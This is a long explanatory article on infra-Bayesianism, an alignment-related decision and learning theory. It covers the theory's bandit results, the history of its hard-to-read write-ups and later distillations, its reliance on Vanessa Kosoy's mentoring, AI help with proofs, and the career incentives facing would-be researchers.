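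If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent can often handle infradistributions with arithmetic alone. Aryal and colleagues describe each one by a finite list of a-measures, the corners of the set, just as the two extreme urns represented all the others. The update keeps straight lines straight, so it never creates new corners, and a program only has to update the listed corners. With infinite histories, the list may be infinite too, and researchers have to prove that the worst case exists.

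Kosoy and Appel's general construction also lets a measure have negative parts, provided the constant is large enough to offset them. This makes some of the theorems neater. The negative parts appear only in intermediate steps, and a newcomer who wants to compute examples can ignore them.

Using only credal sets would be simpler still, but updating a credal set by the consistent rule usually produces something that is no longer a credal set, as happened with the urn. An agent could avoid updating by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it, but the number of possible plans grows extremely quickly with the number of rounds. With two actions and two possible observations in each round, there are more than two billion possible plans for five rounds, because each plan must specify 31 decisions, one for each series of observations the agent might have made so far.

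The bandit papers avoid the problem in another way. Their learners do not update an infradistribution. They keep a record of what they have seen and use it to judge which outcomes are possible. The algorithm in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* builds on a standard textbook method, the upper confidence bound. For an ordinary bandit with payoffs between −1 and 1, that method picks the option with the highest value of

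average payoff so far + 2√(ln N / t),

where N is the total number of rounds and t is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The second term is a bonus for options the learner knows little about. In a game of 1,000 rounds, it is about 1.66 after 10 tries and 0.53 after 100.

The mathematics is even simpler in the linear case that Kosoy and Pathak studied. The expected payoff there depends only on the average outcome, so the learner can work with slices of a ball instead of sets of distributions, and ordinary geometry replaces functional analysis.

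One of their conditions, that no slice comes too close to merely touching the ball at its edge, gives an idea of the level of mathematics. In a ball of radius 1, a flat slice at a height of 1 is a single point, but at a height of 0.99 it is a disc of radius about 0.14. A learner wrong about the height by only 0.01 would therefore be badly wrong about which outcomes are possible. The bound on regret gets worse as the slices get closer to the edge.

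Textbook results also carry over. The ordinary linear bandit, in which the average payoff is a fixed linear function of the chosen option, is a special case of the robust one. Kosoy and Pathak can therefore conclude directly from a known result about the ordinary version that no learner's worst-case regret in the robust version can grow more slowly than √T.

The bandit work is still hard, and the proofs in Kosoy's thesis continue past page 160. But learning theorists are used to this kind of difficulty, and they can check each result against problems they already know.

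Kosoy has expressed doubt about how much generality the theory needs. A comment under Demski's advertisement had stated that the theory's guarantees required a good update rule. Kosoy wasn't sure, and replied that "in practice it seems more important to have nice learning algorithms." Kosoy was also unsure which infradistributions the theory requires, from credal sets up to the most general kind. Physicalism seemed to work better with a broader kind than credal sets, while the early results on learning suggested a narrower class, credal sets defined by linear equations. For infra-Bayesian logic, each choice had advantages.

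Kosoy's bandit papers have since stayed with the narrower theory, which suggests that progress on learning doesn't require the general one. They don't show whether it is needed for problems in which another party predicts the agent's behaviour. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part introduction by Gelb, uses nothing more general than credal sets until the fifth part, which deals with Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. A newcomer can therefore learn most of what the introduction covers, including how agents learn and plan, before needing a-measures.

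### Where different newcomers could start

Recent mathematics graduates are the best prepared for the general theory. Many will have taken courses in topology, measure theory and functional analysis, and could pick up the convex analysis as they go. They would probably still need to learn the theory of bandits and reinforcement learning, which might take another two courses, or 300 hours. Without it, they could follow the proofs about infradistributions but would struggle to judge which theorems matter for learning. Starting with the general theory is also risky because future results on learning may not use it.

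Robust bandits are the natural starting point for a machine learning researcher. Someone who already proves regret bounds could read Kosoy and Pathak after learning only the definition of a credal set and the unusual benchmark for regret. A researcher who mainly trains models would need more preparation, perhaps one course in rigorous probability and one in bandit theory. Either could put off learning about infradistributions until a problem required them.

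A programmer who knows basic probability and linear algebra could start with the finite case, where an a-measure is a short list of numbers and the update takes a few lines of code. The urn would make a good first test, since the program should return 2/3 and 1/3 both before and after the news. Larger problems would soon lead to open questions. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built handles only finitely many outcomes, a small number of hypotheses, and decisions that don't change the situation the agent faces next. Extending it to large problems would require new approximations, and someone who can prove theorems would have to show that they preserve the worst-case guarantee.

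## Why do readers give up on the write-ups, and have better ones helped?

Some readers who knew the mathematics still struggled with the write-ups. Abram Demski placed the March 2022 job advertisement because several people had "bounced off" the posts on infra-Bayesianism, an experience Demski was tempted to call nearly universal. Demski already thought the theory very promising, and had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to the notes more than once, but still couldn't apply the ideas confidently in research. Even major results could go unnoticed. After Kosoy posted the work on physicalism, someone wrote a post asking whether it had been overlooked.

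### What readers complained about

One person who replied to the advertisement had given up after four posts. On a second try, this reader still couldn't say in words what the theory's basic object was, and guessed that it might be a Bayesian model of other Bayesian models. The reader looked for a recorded lecture, found none, and only then realized that Kosoy and Appel were using the posts to explain new research for roughly the first time, rather than to summarize an established theory.

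Another reader wanted a clean, self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insight, even if it lost some generality. At the time, readers could choose between very informal summaries and the full sequence, which seemed to require a lot of dull work before the interesting parts. The reader also suggested a list of common questions, a recorded talk, and a piece containing only examples.

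Length was certainly part of the problem. By LessWrong's estimates, the three main posts of August 2020 take 82 minutes to read and their five proof appendices take another 153. Three more posts had added 157 minutes by April 2021, bringing the total to six and a half hours, not counting time spent working through proofs. Votes fell from 111 points for the introduction to 41 for the second main post and 22 for the third. People often vote for an introduction without reading further, so this is only a rough sign of how many gave up. Demski's advertisement got 130 points, more than any of the posts it was meant to explain.

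A mathematician who had once been excited about mathematical work on alignment raised a different objection, that anyone who didn't already know what the theory was about couldn't tell whether learning it would be worth the time. Readers have to decide whether to study the sequence before they reach the reward at its end.

The day after the advertisement appeared, Morgan Rogers (2022, *Infrabayesianism*) posted it on a chat forum for category theorists, mathematicians who study structures shared by different fields. Rogers described AI safety as a fragmented field with a few advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could follow, and thought category theorists might spot flaws in infra-Bayesianism. The public archive contains no replies, but this is weak evidence that members weren't interested, because Rogers posted the advertisement as a job notice and labelled it "Not category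 theory".

Category theorists took an interest when Kosoy explained the theory in person. *Fuzzy posets of infrabayesian distributions* (Lynch, 2023) describes a day in August 2023 when Kosoy joined a small group working on how to describe a decision problem in less detail. Kosoy told them that sets of distributions have a nicer structure for this purpose than single distributions, and the group started building on the idea the same day.

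### Research published as it was being found

The 2020 posts were hard to read partly because they grew out of a plan for one short write-up. Appel and Kosoy warned readers that the posts had "the math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept depended on the ones before it and nobody could take it all in at one sitting. They offered a group reading on a chat server, where they could answer questions.

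The theory kept changing after Appel and Kosoy published it, as their treatment of Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose one box holds $1, and a second holds $100 only if a predictor expected the player to take the second box alone. An agent that simply assumes the worst takes both boxes, because the second might be empty and $1 is better than nothing. Appel and Kosoy wanted the agent to treat a wrong prediction as impossible, so they assigned wrong predictions an infinite payoff, called Nirvana.

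| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second box only | $100 | Nirvana | $100 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The worst case is never Nirvana, so only correct predictions count, and the agent takes only the second box. In 2020 this trick was an awkward addition to the theory, with one version that was mathematically ugly and another that applied to fewer problems. Appel later wrote that it had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. By then Appel could explain much of the theory better than the existing posts did.

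The vocabulary changed too. Lynch used "infradistribution" to mean a credal set, which the 2020 posts would treat as only a special case of an infradistribution. A commenter on *Kosoy's infrabayesian monad* mentioned several varieties of infra-Bayesian belief and preferred one called "homogeneous ultracontributions". Gelb's recent introduction uses "supracontributions" and has the agent minimise its worst-case loss, whereas the 2020 agent maximises its worst-case gain. The two rules are equivalent, but a reader who moves between the texts has to reverse the signs.

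Appel and Kosoy have since added a note to the 2020 introduction advising newcomers not to start there, because the sequence "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". They recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. But at the end of 2025, LessWrong's page on the theory still directed people to the 2020 sequence and listed its introduction first. The page's description dated from March 2022.

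Appel had also been writing a "living textbook", to be updated as the theory developed. When someone putting together a curriculum asked for a public version, Appel recommended a set of exercises instead. The textbook isn't among the posts on LessWrong's page.

### Explanations from 2021 and 2022

Other people started writing distillations within months. Adam Shimi's January 2021 overview explained why the theory exists, mapped the first few posts, and followed one path through them to Newcomb's problem. Shimi suggested either a quick read or a careful one taking between two hours and an afternoon.

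Shimi's most useful simplification was to assume finitely many outcomes. With only two, such as rain and dry weather, an a-measure is three numbers, so a reader can picture an infradistribution as a shape in three-dimensional space. Shimi left out most of the proofs and was not sure of having understood them all.

The AXRP interview with Kosoy followed in March 2021. One person who replied to Demski thought it was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, said the interview made the sequence clear enough to summarise. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, meant it to provide context for the posts, not replace them, and someone who has only heard the interview can't do a calculation with the theory.

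*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), by a blogger called Jan, explained only the update rule, using pictures and school mathematics. In its example, someone searches for a phone in a dark room, with two rough guesses about where it is and a blinking light as evidence. The result depends on g, the payoff in the cases the evidence has ruled out. Jan described g more loosely as how much the agent cares about things the evidence has made unlikely. Jan's two settings for g, 0 and 1, correspond to the urn in which yellow loses and the urn in which yellow wins.

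Jan's post didn't explain why a payoff that can no longer happen should matter. Jan had read the original argument for this at least twice without following it. One reader was "much more confused" after reading the post and asked for it to be either less formal or more formal. Jan agreed that it was too vague, but said a rigorous version would have needed a tiresome amount of measure theory.

Thomas Larsen's May 2022 post covered realizability and Newcomb's problem with very little mathematics. Larsen used a two-bit world to show how a Bayesian agent can become certain of something false, and Minecraft as an example of a world too large for a player to model exactly. He called any convex set of distributions an infradistribution, leaving out the scales and constants that make updating work. One reader asked how the agent chooses its set of possible worlds, since an agent that included every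 world would behave absurdly. Larsen replied that the full framework was very complicated and that the post was only meant to motivate it.

These posts could help someone decide whether to study the theory. Demski already wanted to use it but couldn't, and Appel wrote the exercises for people in that position. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) leads the reader to reinvent the basic theory through a series of proofs. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Larsen polished Appel's draft, and Viktoria Malyasova and others tested it.

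The exercises begin with functions of one variable. The reader proves that a curve that bends downward, like an arch, is the lower edge of all the straight lines lying above it, so its height at any point is the height of the lowest line there. The reader then replaces the numbers on the horizontal axis with payoffs. Each line becomes an a-measure, and taking the lowest line becomes taking the worst case. The reader has then proved the worst-case rule, which readers of the other explanations had to accept without proof.

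That first sheet stops at this theorem, which Appel admitted was some distance from later work. Appel promised more sheets, but LessWrong's page lists only Part 1. Appel had earlier said that nobody could judge how hard the exercises were unless someone worked through all of them, and that few people did. One reader of the published version posted a full set of solutions. Another warned that people with no experience of proofs might get stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't.

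Parker and Garrod also made a series of introductory videos, which came out three weeks after the exercises. They and their collaborators had spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mostly by working on the exercises, and then about 320 hours writing, filming and editing. The first four videos cover background, and later ones explain how the theory fits into Kosoy's wider agenda and how it might be used in an alignment proposal. The makers expected parts of the proposal to be out of date by the time people watched. They also left the technical details to the exercises, so viewers who wanted to do research still had most of the work to do.

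### The contest and the explanations of 2023

A commenter on Demski's advertisement suggested that a prize might work better than a job. Another doubted that anyone would take on such a long and difficult project for a chance of winning, and a third thought that a few 100-hour tasks might need $50,000 to $100,000.

In March 2023, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a much smaller prize of $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and other people added $980. No entry matched the request exactly, but in May Wentworth awarded 75% of the money ($1,110) to David Matolcsi for a non-technical explanation that takes about nine minutes to read.

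Wentworth thought Matolcsi's explanation was the best conceptual one so far, and the only introduction that presented the ideas very differently from the original. It gave Wentworth a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and roughly why. But Matolcsi used no mathematics, and the main thing missing was a connection between the concepts and the formal theory. The contest cost $1,480 and produced a good explanation for beginners, but not the translation that would have let game theorists use what they already knew.

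*Untangling Infrabayesianism* (August 2023) is Lorxus's 28-page attempt to explain the formal theory to readers who know basic topology, linear algebra and a little measure theory. Lorxus found the original notation often unclear or missing, replaced much of it, and planned a dictionary for translating between the two notations. Lorxus thought readers who hadn't looked closely at the 2020 posts would have an advantage, because they would have less to unlearn.

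The new version helped only people who already had the prerequisites. One reader could follow neither it nor the original. Another wanted a single page, and thought nobody would start on 12,000 words of mathematics without first knowing what the theory promised. Someone wrote a short pitch in the comments, which Lorxus thought was approximately right. When a reader later asked for an explanation in very simple words, Lorxus wasn't sure it still made sense to write one "now that the foundations have been changed a bunch".

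*An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023) came out the following month as a companion for readers with less mathematics. It was meant to be at the level of a school probability class and included simple practice calculations, which few of the earlier explanations had offered. The writer had set it aside for a while, then posted it "80%-baked", with the answer sheet unfinished.

### Gelb's sequence and the job advertisement

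Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published between May and December 2025, is the most complete of the distillations. By LessWrong's estimates, its five parts take 79 minutes to read, almost the same as the three main posts of 2020, but Gelb uses the second-longest part, Part 2, to teach ordinary reinforcement learning before starting on the new theory. The proof appendices take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for those of the 2020 posts.

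The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers a topic that most earlier explanations left out, decision processes in which each action leads to a credal set over possible next states. Suppose a robot's full model of a building includes every position in every room, and a simpler model includes only the rooms. The chance of getting through a door might be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on where in the room the robot is standing. The simpler model can keep the whole range, and a plan that does well in its worst case will do at least as well in the full model. This example gives readers a practical reason to want credal sets that doesn't depend on predictors or paradoxes.

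The final part applies the more general theory to Newcomb's problem and several related puzzles, which the agent meets repeatedly so that it can learn. Gelb's outline doesn't include physicalism or infra-Bayesian logic, so anyone interested in those still has to read the older posts. The material is also much more advanced than Matolcsi's or the videos. Readers have to follow proofs, and some did so closely enough to find mistakes in the definitions, which Gelb corrected.

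Gelb may be the person hired through Demski's advertisement. A commenter asked whether anyone had got the job and gone on to produce anything, and was told only "Yes". In the first part of the sequence, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb explains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the work, which continued at CORAL. MIRI, a research organisation, has long supported Kosoy, and Demski worked there in 2022. Gelb had helped with the videos by that September, and the sequence closely matches the ground-up explanation that Demski wanted.

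The connection is therefore likely, but neither Demski nor Gelb appears to have confirmed it publicly. If it is right, the first part came out 37 months after the advertisement. In the meantime, newcomers had the 2020 posts and some partial explanations.

### More readers, but few new researchers

Better explanations have helped some people, including Wentworth, understand the theory. A reader of Gelb's first part called it the best explanation they had seen. People who read or wrote a distillation and then went on to do research on it are much harder to find.

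Shimi, Larsen and Jan each have one post under their own name on LessWrong's page. The school-level introduction is also its writer's only named post there. Parker and Garrod have none, although some posts on the page show no author. Lorxus entered a research prize two months after the redistillation and has nothing later on the page. Matolcsi published a long critical review and a technical post on performance guarantees two months before the prize-winning explanation.

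Malyasova came closest to doing what Demski might have hoped for. After testing the exercises, Malyasova published a post in March 2023 on fixed points in "mortal population games". But Malyasova had already written about a learning theory theorem in April 2022, before the exercises came out, so the exercises may not have led to the later post.

Readers who never wrote an explanation are harder to trace. The forum lists incoming links under each post, and the only one from 2026 to Gelb's first part comes from an April comment on Kosoy's page. Someone linked to the exercises from another user's page later that month. These lists leave out academic papers and private recommendations, so they understate how many people use either resource. Still, they don't show a new group of researchers building on Gelb's work.

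There is some evidence of demand for better write-ups. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) reports that the programme's organiser found it very hard to write research guides for participants, partly because of the mathematics, and planned to start the next time with a reading list that included Gelb's sequence and the exercises. That may bring in more readers. The largest group of new authors in 2026, Aryal and fourteen colleagues, came together through a training programme, so it is hard to tell how much of their help came from the write-ups and how much from each other.

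It is too early to conclude that explanation doesn't work. Most of the distillations before 2025 introduced the motivation, and the more technical ones were unfinished, covered only the beginning, or used definitions that soon changed. Nobody had a complete and current account to learn from until December 2025, and a year is a short time to learn a theory, find a problem and publish a result.

Even with a perfect textbook, a newcomer would still need a problem to work on. Appel and Kosoy wrote in 2020 that plenty of research was ready for others to take up. Two years later, a reader of the exercises asked whether there was a list of open problems that someone could realistically solve, and whether the authors would publish in a journal so that other researchers could cite the work. Kosoy's recent papers have gone a long way towards meeting the request for citable publications, but the distillations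 were not designed to provide open problems.

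## How much depends on Vanessa Kosoy, and how much mentoring can she give?

Kosoy came up with most of the open problems in infra-Bayesianism and most of the definitions that make them precise. Kosoy also leads CORAL's research, supervises newcomers and applies for funding. Appel is the only other person who has worked on the theory since the beginning and still appears to hold a research position in it.

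### What Kosoy and Appel each do

In the introduction to their 2020 sequence, Appel and Kosoy wrote that Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems". Appel turned Kosoy's proof sketches into full proofs and wrote up the posts. They also said the sequence would not exist without both of them, which is easy to believe because the proof appendices take nearly twice as long to read as the main posts.

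Appel has also done much of the teaching. People who wanted to join the group reading had to message Appel for a link. Appel drafted the exercises and answered technical questions under the posts. One reader, for instance, asked whether a worst-case rule would make an agent choosing between slot machines think only about a meteor that might kill it whichever machine it picks.

Appel answered that a hypothesis doesn't affect the decision if it gives every action the same value. Suppose two machines are worth 0.6 and 0.3 under an ordinary hypothesis with weight 0.95, and both are worth 0 under a meteor hypothesis with weight 0.05. The agent values them at 0.57 and 0.285, so it still prefers the first. The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to people, would still be worth something if a meteor were coming. Appel agreed, but pointed out that an agent with these weights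 would take such an action only if it gave up very little value in the world without a meteor.

Research that Appel has led alone is harder to find. Kosoy is an author of all six main theoretical works. Appel's name comes first on their 2025 paper with Kosoy, but learning theorists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order is weak evidence of who did what. If Appel left, the theory would lose its most experienced teacher and someone who can complete long proofs, while Kosoy's departure would probably remove its main source of new problems.

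Some of the funding also depends on Kosoy. In the application to hire a third researcher for CORAL, Kosoy listed five sources of funding for the previous year. Two of these, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave their grants to Kosoy personally rather than to CORAL. The application also named training the new researcher as one of the project's goals, so even a successful hire would at first have taken up the existing team's time.

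### Framing a problem and solving it

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described going back and forth between turning an informal problem into mathematics and solving the resulting mathematical problem. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original problem, Kosoy revises its assumptions. Sometimes the mathematics suggests a new way to think about the informal idea.

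One example in the interview is an AI that sees the world through a camera. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI could consider the hypothesis that physics works normally except when all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because the laws of nature don't depend on one camera. But if the AI describes the world only in terms of its own observations, "all the pixels are black" is a very simple condition. The hypothesis is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics, so the AI has little reason to reject it.

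Something has clearly gone wrong, but there is no theorem to prove until someone decides what sort of hypothesis the AI should use instead. In physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's answer was to describe the universe from the outside and have the agent search it for places where its own program is running. The agent should expect to see whatever inputs the program receives there.

This first step is harder to hand over because judging a definition requires understanding both the mathematics and its purpose, whereas a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing why anyone wanted the theorem. A definition can be consistent, and even lead to elegant theorems, but still fail to address the original problem. To find out whether it does, someone has to work out its consequences and judge whether they make sense for a real agent.

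Researchers can also discover a flaw late. Kosoy and Appel found the weakness of ordinary credal sets only when they looked for an update rule, Kosoy told AXRP in 2021.

Kosoy's way of choosing simplifications adds to the difficulty. Kosoy starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, then tries to remove them one at a time. The bandit papers fit this pattern, since a bandit learner's choices never change the situation it faces next. Kosoy works on several problems this way and expects to merge them as the assumptions are removed. Choosing definitions for one problem therefore requires some idea of what the others will need, which a newcomer working on a single project won't have.

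Other people have taken over the second step. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy outlined a way to describe quantum mechanics with physicalism. Quantum theory gives the probabilities for each measurement, but some pairs of measurements can't be made together. Kosoy's hypothesis fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately and leaves the correlations between results unspecified. Kosoy had sketched a proof that the hypothesis reproduces the usual predictions, but had worked out the details only for simple special cases. About two years later, Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that a collaborator, Gergely Szucs (probably the forum author Yegreg), was developing the idea. Szucs had plenty of difficult work to do, but Kosoy had already chosen the central definition.

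### The mentoring on offer

Kosoy offered to train people before infra-Bayesianism had a name. Kosoy's *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship* dates from a time when nobody else was working on the learning-theoretic agenda. In it, Kosoy set aside about four hours a week for mentoring, by video call, chat or email, in subjects from linear algebra to learning theory, and possibly much more for people who worked on the agenda itself.

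Sixteen people wrote to Kosoy, who closed the mentoring offer once there were enough candidates and accepted three. All three dropped out after a few months. Kosoy didn't know why, but suggested the cause could have been poor mentoring, a poor choice of candidates, a lack of suitable candidates, or bad luck. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is right. At the planned rate, three months of mentoring would have taken about 50 hours of Kosoy's time.

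When the mentoring offer closed, the offer of collaboration stayed open, but only to researchers who had a record of original work in mathematics or theoretical computer science and could take on open problems "without much guidance".

Some informal help has been available. The 2020 sequence came with a group reading on Discord, and at the end of a 2022 interview Kosoy invited listeners to email specific questions or ideas for collaboration. Kosoy has also mentored through MATS. According to *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, the notice for a later round, one former scholar had taken a long-term position working on the agenda.

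In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (February 2025), Kosoy proposed a three-month summer programme for two to four people. It would have offered a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in person. Kosoy planned to do most of the mentoring. Applicants would have needed to have proved original theorems and to pass a mathematics test, and Kosoy expected most of them to be doctoral students or postdocs.

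The participants would have chosen projects from Kosoy's list. A typical project was to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. So even here, most of the framing would have been done before the participants arrived.

Interest was modest, and Kosoy asked people who had decided not to apply why. Pathak, who later joined CORAL, had already asked to see the list of projects, because applying would take a lot of time. Kosoy added some examples to the post. She later cancelled the programme because it lacked funding, not because she lacked time to mentor.

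### Why someone short of researchers turns beginners away

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy said that the main bottleneck was "just in having more people working on this theory". The question was how theorists and experimenters could work together on AI alignment, so the answer covered more than infra-Bayesianism, but infra-Bayesianism is a good example. In a review of *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, the post that announced the 2024 thesis, Kosoy noted that the problem still had no computationally efficient algorithm, probably because "nobody got around to solving it".

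Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper supplied one for a special case, though its hardness results suggest that the problem was harder than Kosoy's remark implied. Still, an important question about the thesis had stayed open until someone had enough time to work on it.

Kosoy badly needs more researchers but prefers those who need little help. This makes sense because every trainee takes up her time, which is the scarcest. Suppose that a beginner needs 100 hours of her attention and that one beginner in ten goes on to do research on the theory. Kosoy then spends 1,000 hours, or more than half a working year, for each new researcher. If an experienced mathematician needs 20 hours and half of them stay, she spends 40 hours for each new researcher. These figures are invented, but they could be badly wrong and the experienced mathematician would still be the better choice.

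But few people qualify. Someone who can already solve open problems alone usually has other problems to work on, and a beginner can't become experienced in the theory without some help. More mentors would ease this. Through SPAR, Paul Rapoport supervised all fourteen coauthors on the 2026 experiments, nearly five times as many people as Kosoy accepted in the first mentoring offer. Neither Kosoy nor Appel was an author. But the experiments needed less new theory than most of Kosoy's projects, so this doesn't show that Rapoport or anyone else could supervise those.

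### Whom can an outsider ask?

Because there are so few experts, outsiders struggle to get an independent opinion. A LessWrong reader once asked one of the founders of AI alignment research what to make of infra-Bayesianism, because very few people seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims directly. The reader thought that most people who did discuss the theory were impressed by it. That is only weak evidence in its favour, since people who expected little from the theory probably never spent months learning it.

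An outsider could ask Appel or Pathak, but both work with Kosoy. Specialists can judge some parts of the theory. Decision theorists know the problem of updating sets of probabilities, and learning theorists can check the regret bounds. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a shortened version of Kosoy's thesis, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted the 2025 paper with Appel. Reviewers there can assess whether the proofs are sound and whether learning theorists should care about them, but they don't have to decide whether the work will help anyone build a safe AI, which is what a potential recruit from AI safety most wants to know.

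By 2026, it is reasonable to look for results produced without Kosoy's involvement. In 2020, a defender of the theory could fairly have replied that new research programmes often begin with one or two people, because nobody else can contribute until the founders have explained what they are doing.

In Kosoy's view, the most interesting regret bound for an infra-Bayesian problem before the thesis was one that Tian and colleagues proved while working on something else. This suggests that the questions are natural, because people with other motives arrive at them too. Their result did not add anyone to the group working on infra-Bayesianism.

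The experiments by Aryal and colleagues are the clearest case of people outside Kosoy's group deliberately using the theory. Besides the tests with risky worlds, they tried their agent on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. One box always held $1, and the other held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first box behind. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent earns an average of 10α dollars by taking only the second box and 1 + 10(1 − α) dollars by taking both. Taking only the second box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and their agent switched its choice at that value.

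The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tested whether the program worked and didn't reveal anything new about the problem. Aryal and colleagues took the basic definitions, including those of an infradistribution and an update, from the existing theory, but made their own choices about how to store beliefs in a computer.

Independent work on the more ambitious parts of the theory is much harder to find. Szucs developed the quantum mechanics idea as Kosoy's collaborator. Marcus Ogren, who has also written about physicalism, is Kosoy's spouse, according to the acknowledgements in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Their work may be as good as an independent researcher's, but it doesn't show that research could continue without Kosoy.

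### Can AI make up for the missing researchers?

By 2026, AI systems could do much of what Appel did in 2020. In May, Kearns and Roth (2026) reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools could write rigorous proofs when prompted with only a high-level sketch. Both researchers study machine learning theory, the field closest to Kosoy's recent papers.

Kosoy and Pathak disclose in their October paper that they brainstormed with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6 over a few months, and that the models helped them find relevant literature. GPT-6 Astra's main contribution was the step from T^(2/3) to √T, which needed a learner that reacts faster.

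The slower learner plays an option for a fixed number of rounds, and only then checks whether the average outcome fits what it believed possible. The faster one checks after every round, stopping early if the outcomes are far from what it expected and carrying on for longer if the mismatch is small. It also scores options in a new way, penalising unexpected outcomes instead of leaving them out. This took some invention, so the AI did more than fill in routine steps.

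AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix. Kosoy and Pathak gave the models notes and detailed writing guidelines, then corrected the drafts over many rounds. They wrote most of the main text themselves. Using the models probably saved a good deal of work, but two people who understood the subject still had to direct them.

Kosoy's thesis had already introduced the robust bandit and its worst-case benchmark, so the AI had a precise target when it improved the bound. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem from his own research in pure mathematics whose full proof would have needed hundreds of pages of details. He never doubted that it was true or that he could prove it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state, although he adds that research isn't always like this.

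If the same holds for infra-Bayesianism, AI will ease the shortage of people who can prove theorems and leave the choice of definitions as the main constraint. Faster proofs would help with definitions too, because Kosoy could find out within days instead of months that a definition has unacceptable consequences. A newcomer could try out several definitions with an AI and bring only the most promising one to an expert. An AI might also propose good definitions, but there is no published example of this in infra-Bayesianism yet.

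It is less clear that AI will bring more people into the field. Participants in Kosoy's 2025 programme would have taken an existing idea, written it up rigorously and proved some basic results. An AI can now do much of that work, so Kosoy needs trainees for it less than before, but doing it is also how trainees would have learned enough to start choosing definitions.

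## Why do mathematicians and AI safety researchers choose other work?

People who could do original research on infra-Bayesianism usually have other options. A doctoral student in mathematics or theoretical computer science needs a supervisor who can judge the work, journals or conferences that will publish it, other researchers who will cite it, and eventually a department that wants to hire in the subject. Until 2025, infra-Bayesianism offered very little of this. Publishing has since become much easier, but only for some parts of the theory.

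### Publication, citations and supervision

Kosoy and Appel published the 2020 sequence and the 2021 work on physicalism as forum posts, which were open to readers' comments but not peer-reviewed. The first peer-reviewed papers came out in the summer of 2025. By then, someone who had started a five-year doctorate when the 2020 sequence appeared would have been finishing it. The Conference on Learning Theory, the field's main specialist conference, published Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a shortened version of Kosoy's master's thesis.

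Referees don't seem to have been the obstacle. The journal received Kosoy's paper in November 2024 and published it eight months later. The 2026 Conference on Learning Theory then accepted Kosoy's paper on ambiguous predictions. Most doctoral students would be pleased with three such papers in about a year. But all three are about how well an agent can learn. Nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed paper on physicalism or on the general theory of infradistributions, so specialising in either would still be a considerable risk for a student.

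Forum posts also get few academic citations. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's own journal paper, cites 15 works, and the only one by Kosoy is the thesis itself. It doesn't cite the 2020 proofs that Appel worked on for months, although Kosoy thanks Appel for reading drafts and finding errors. The omission is reasonable because the bandit proofs don't use infradistributions. Still, a young researcher could write something that influences everyone in the subject and have no citations to show a hiring committee.

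Supervision is harder to arrange than publication. Kosoy is still a doctoral student, so she probably can't officially supervise anyone. Two learning theorists, Shai Shalev-Shwartz at the Hebrew University and Shay Moran at the Technion, have taken her on as a student, which suggests universities will accept the subject. But Kosoy arrived with her own research programme, while an ordinary student relies on a supervisor to suggest a problem and to notice when it isn't worth another year. A professor could officially supervise such a student while Kosoy gave advice, but there is no known example of this.

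A student could at least find problems to work on in the journal paper, which ends with five directions for research. One is to find efficient algorithms. Another concerns ordinary linear bandits, where Kosoy's regret bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while an earlier bound grows only linearly. Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor of the dimension, and Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case. Both advances came from CORAL, but the journal paper has been out for less than 18 months, so it is too early to conclude that outsiders aren't interested.

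### Kosoy's own career

Kosoy told Petillo that as a child she had expected to become a theoretical physicist, but after a bachelor's degree in mathematics she went into the software industry instead of following the usual academic route. She worked mostly on computer vision, as an engineer, team leader and research manager, and also had her own startup and worked as a consultant.

About ten years before that interview, held around the start of 2024, she came across work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general AI. The mathematics attracted her first. She became worried about the risks only when she saw that nothing in the models would make an AI care about people. She did research in her free time and posted it on LessWrong, which led to invitations to workshops. MIRI then offered to pay for some of the work, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later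 let her do it full time.

Her postgraduate degrees came after the infra-Bayesian sequence. She finished her master's thesis nearly four years later, in 2024, on a Hebrew University scholarship for outstanding students. By June 2025 she was at the Technion.

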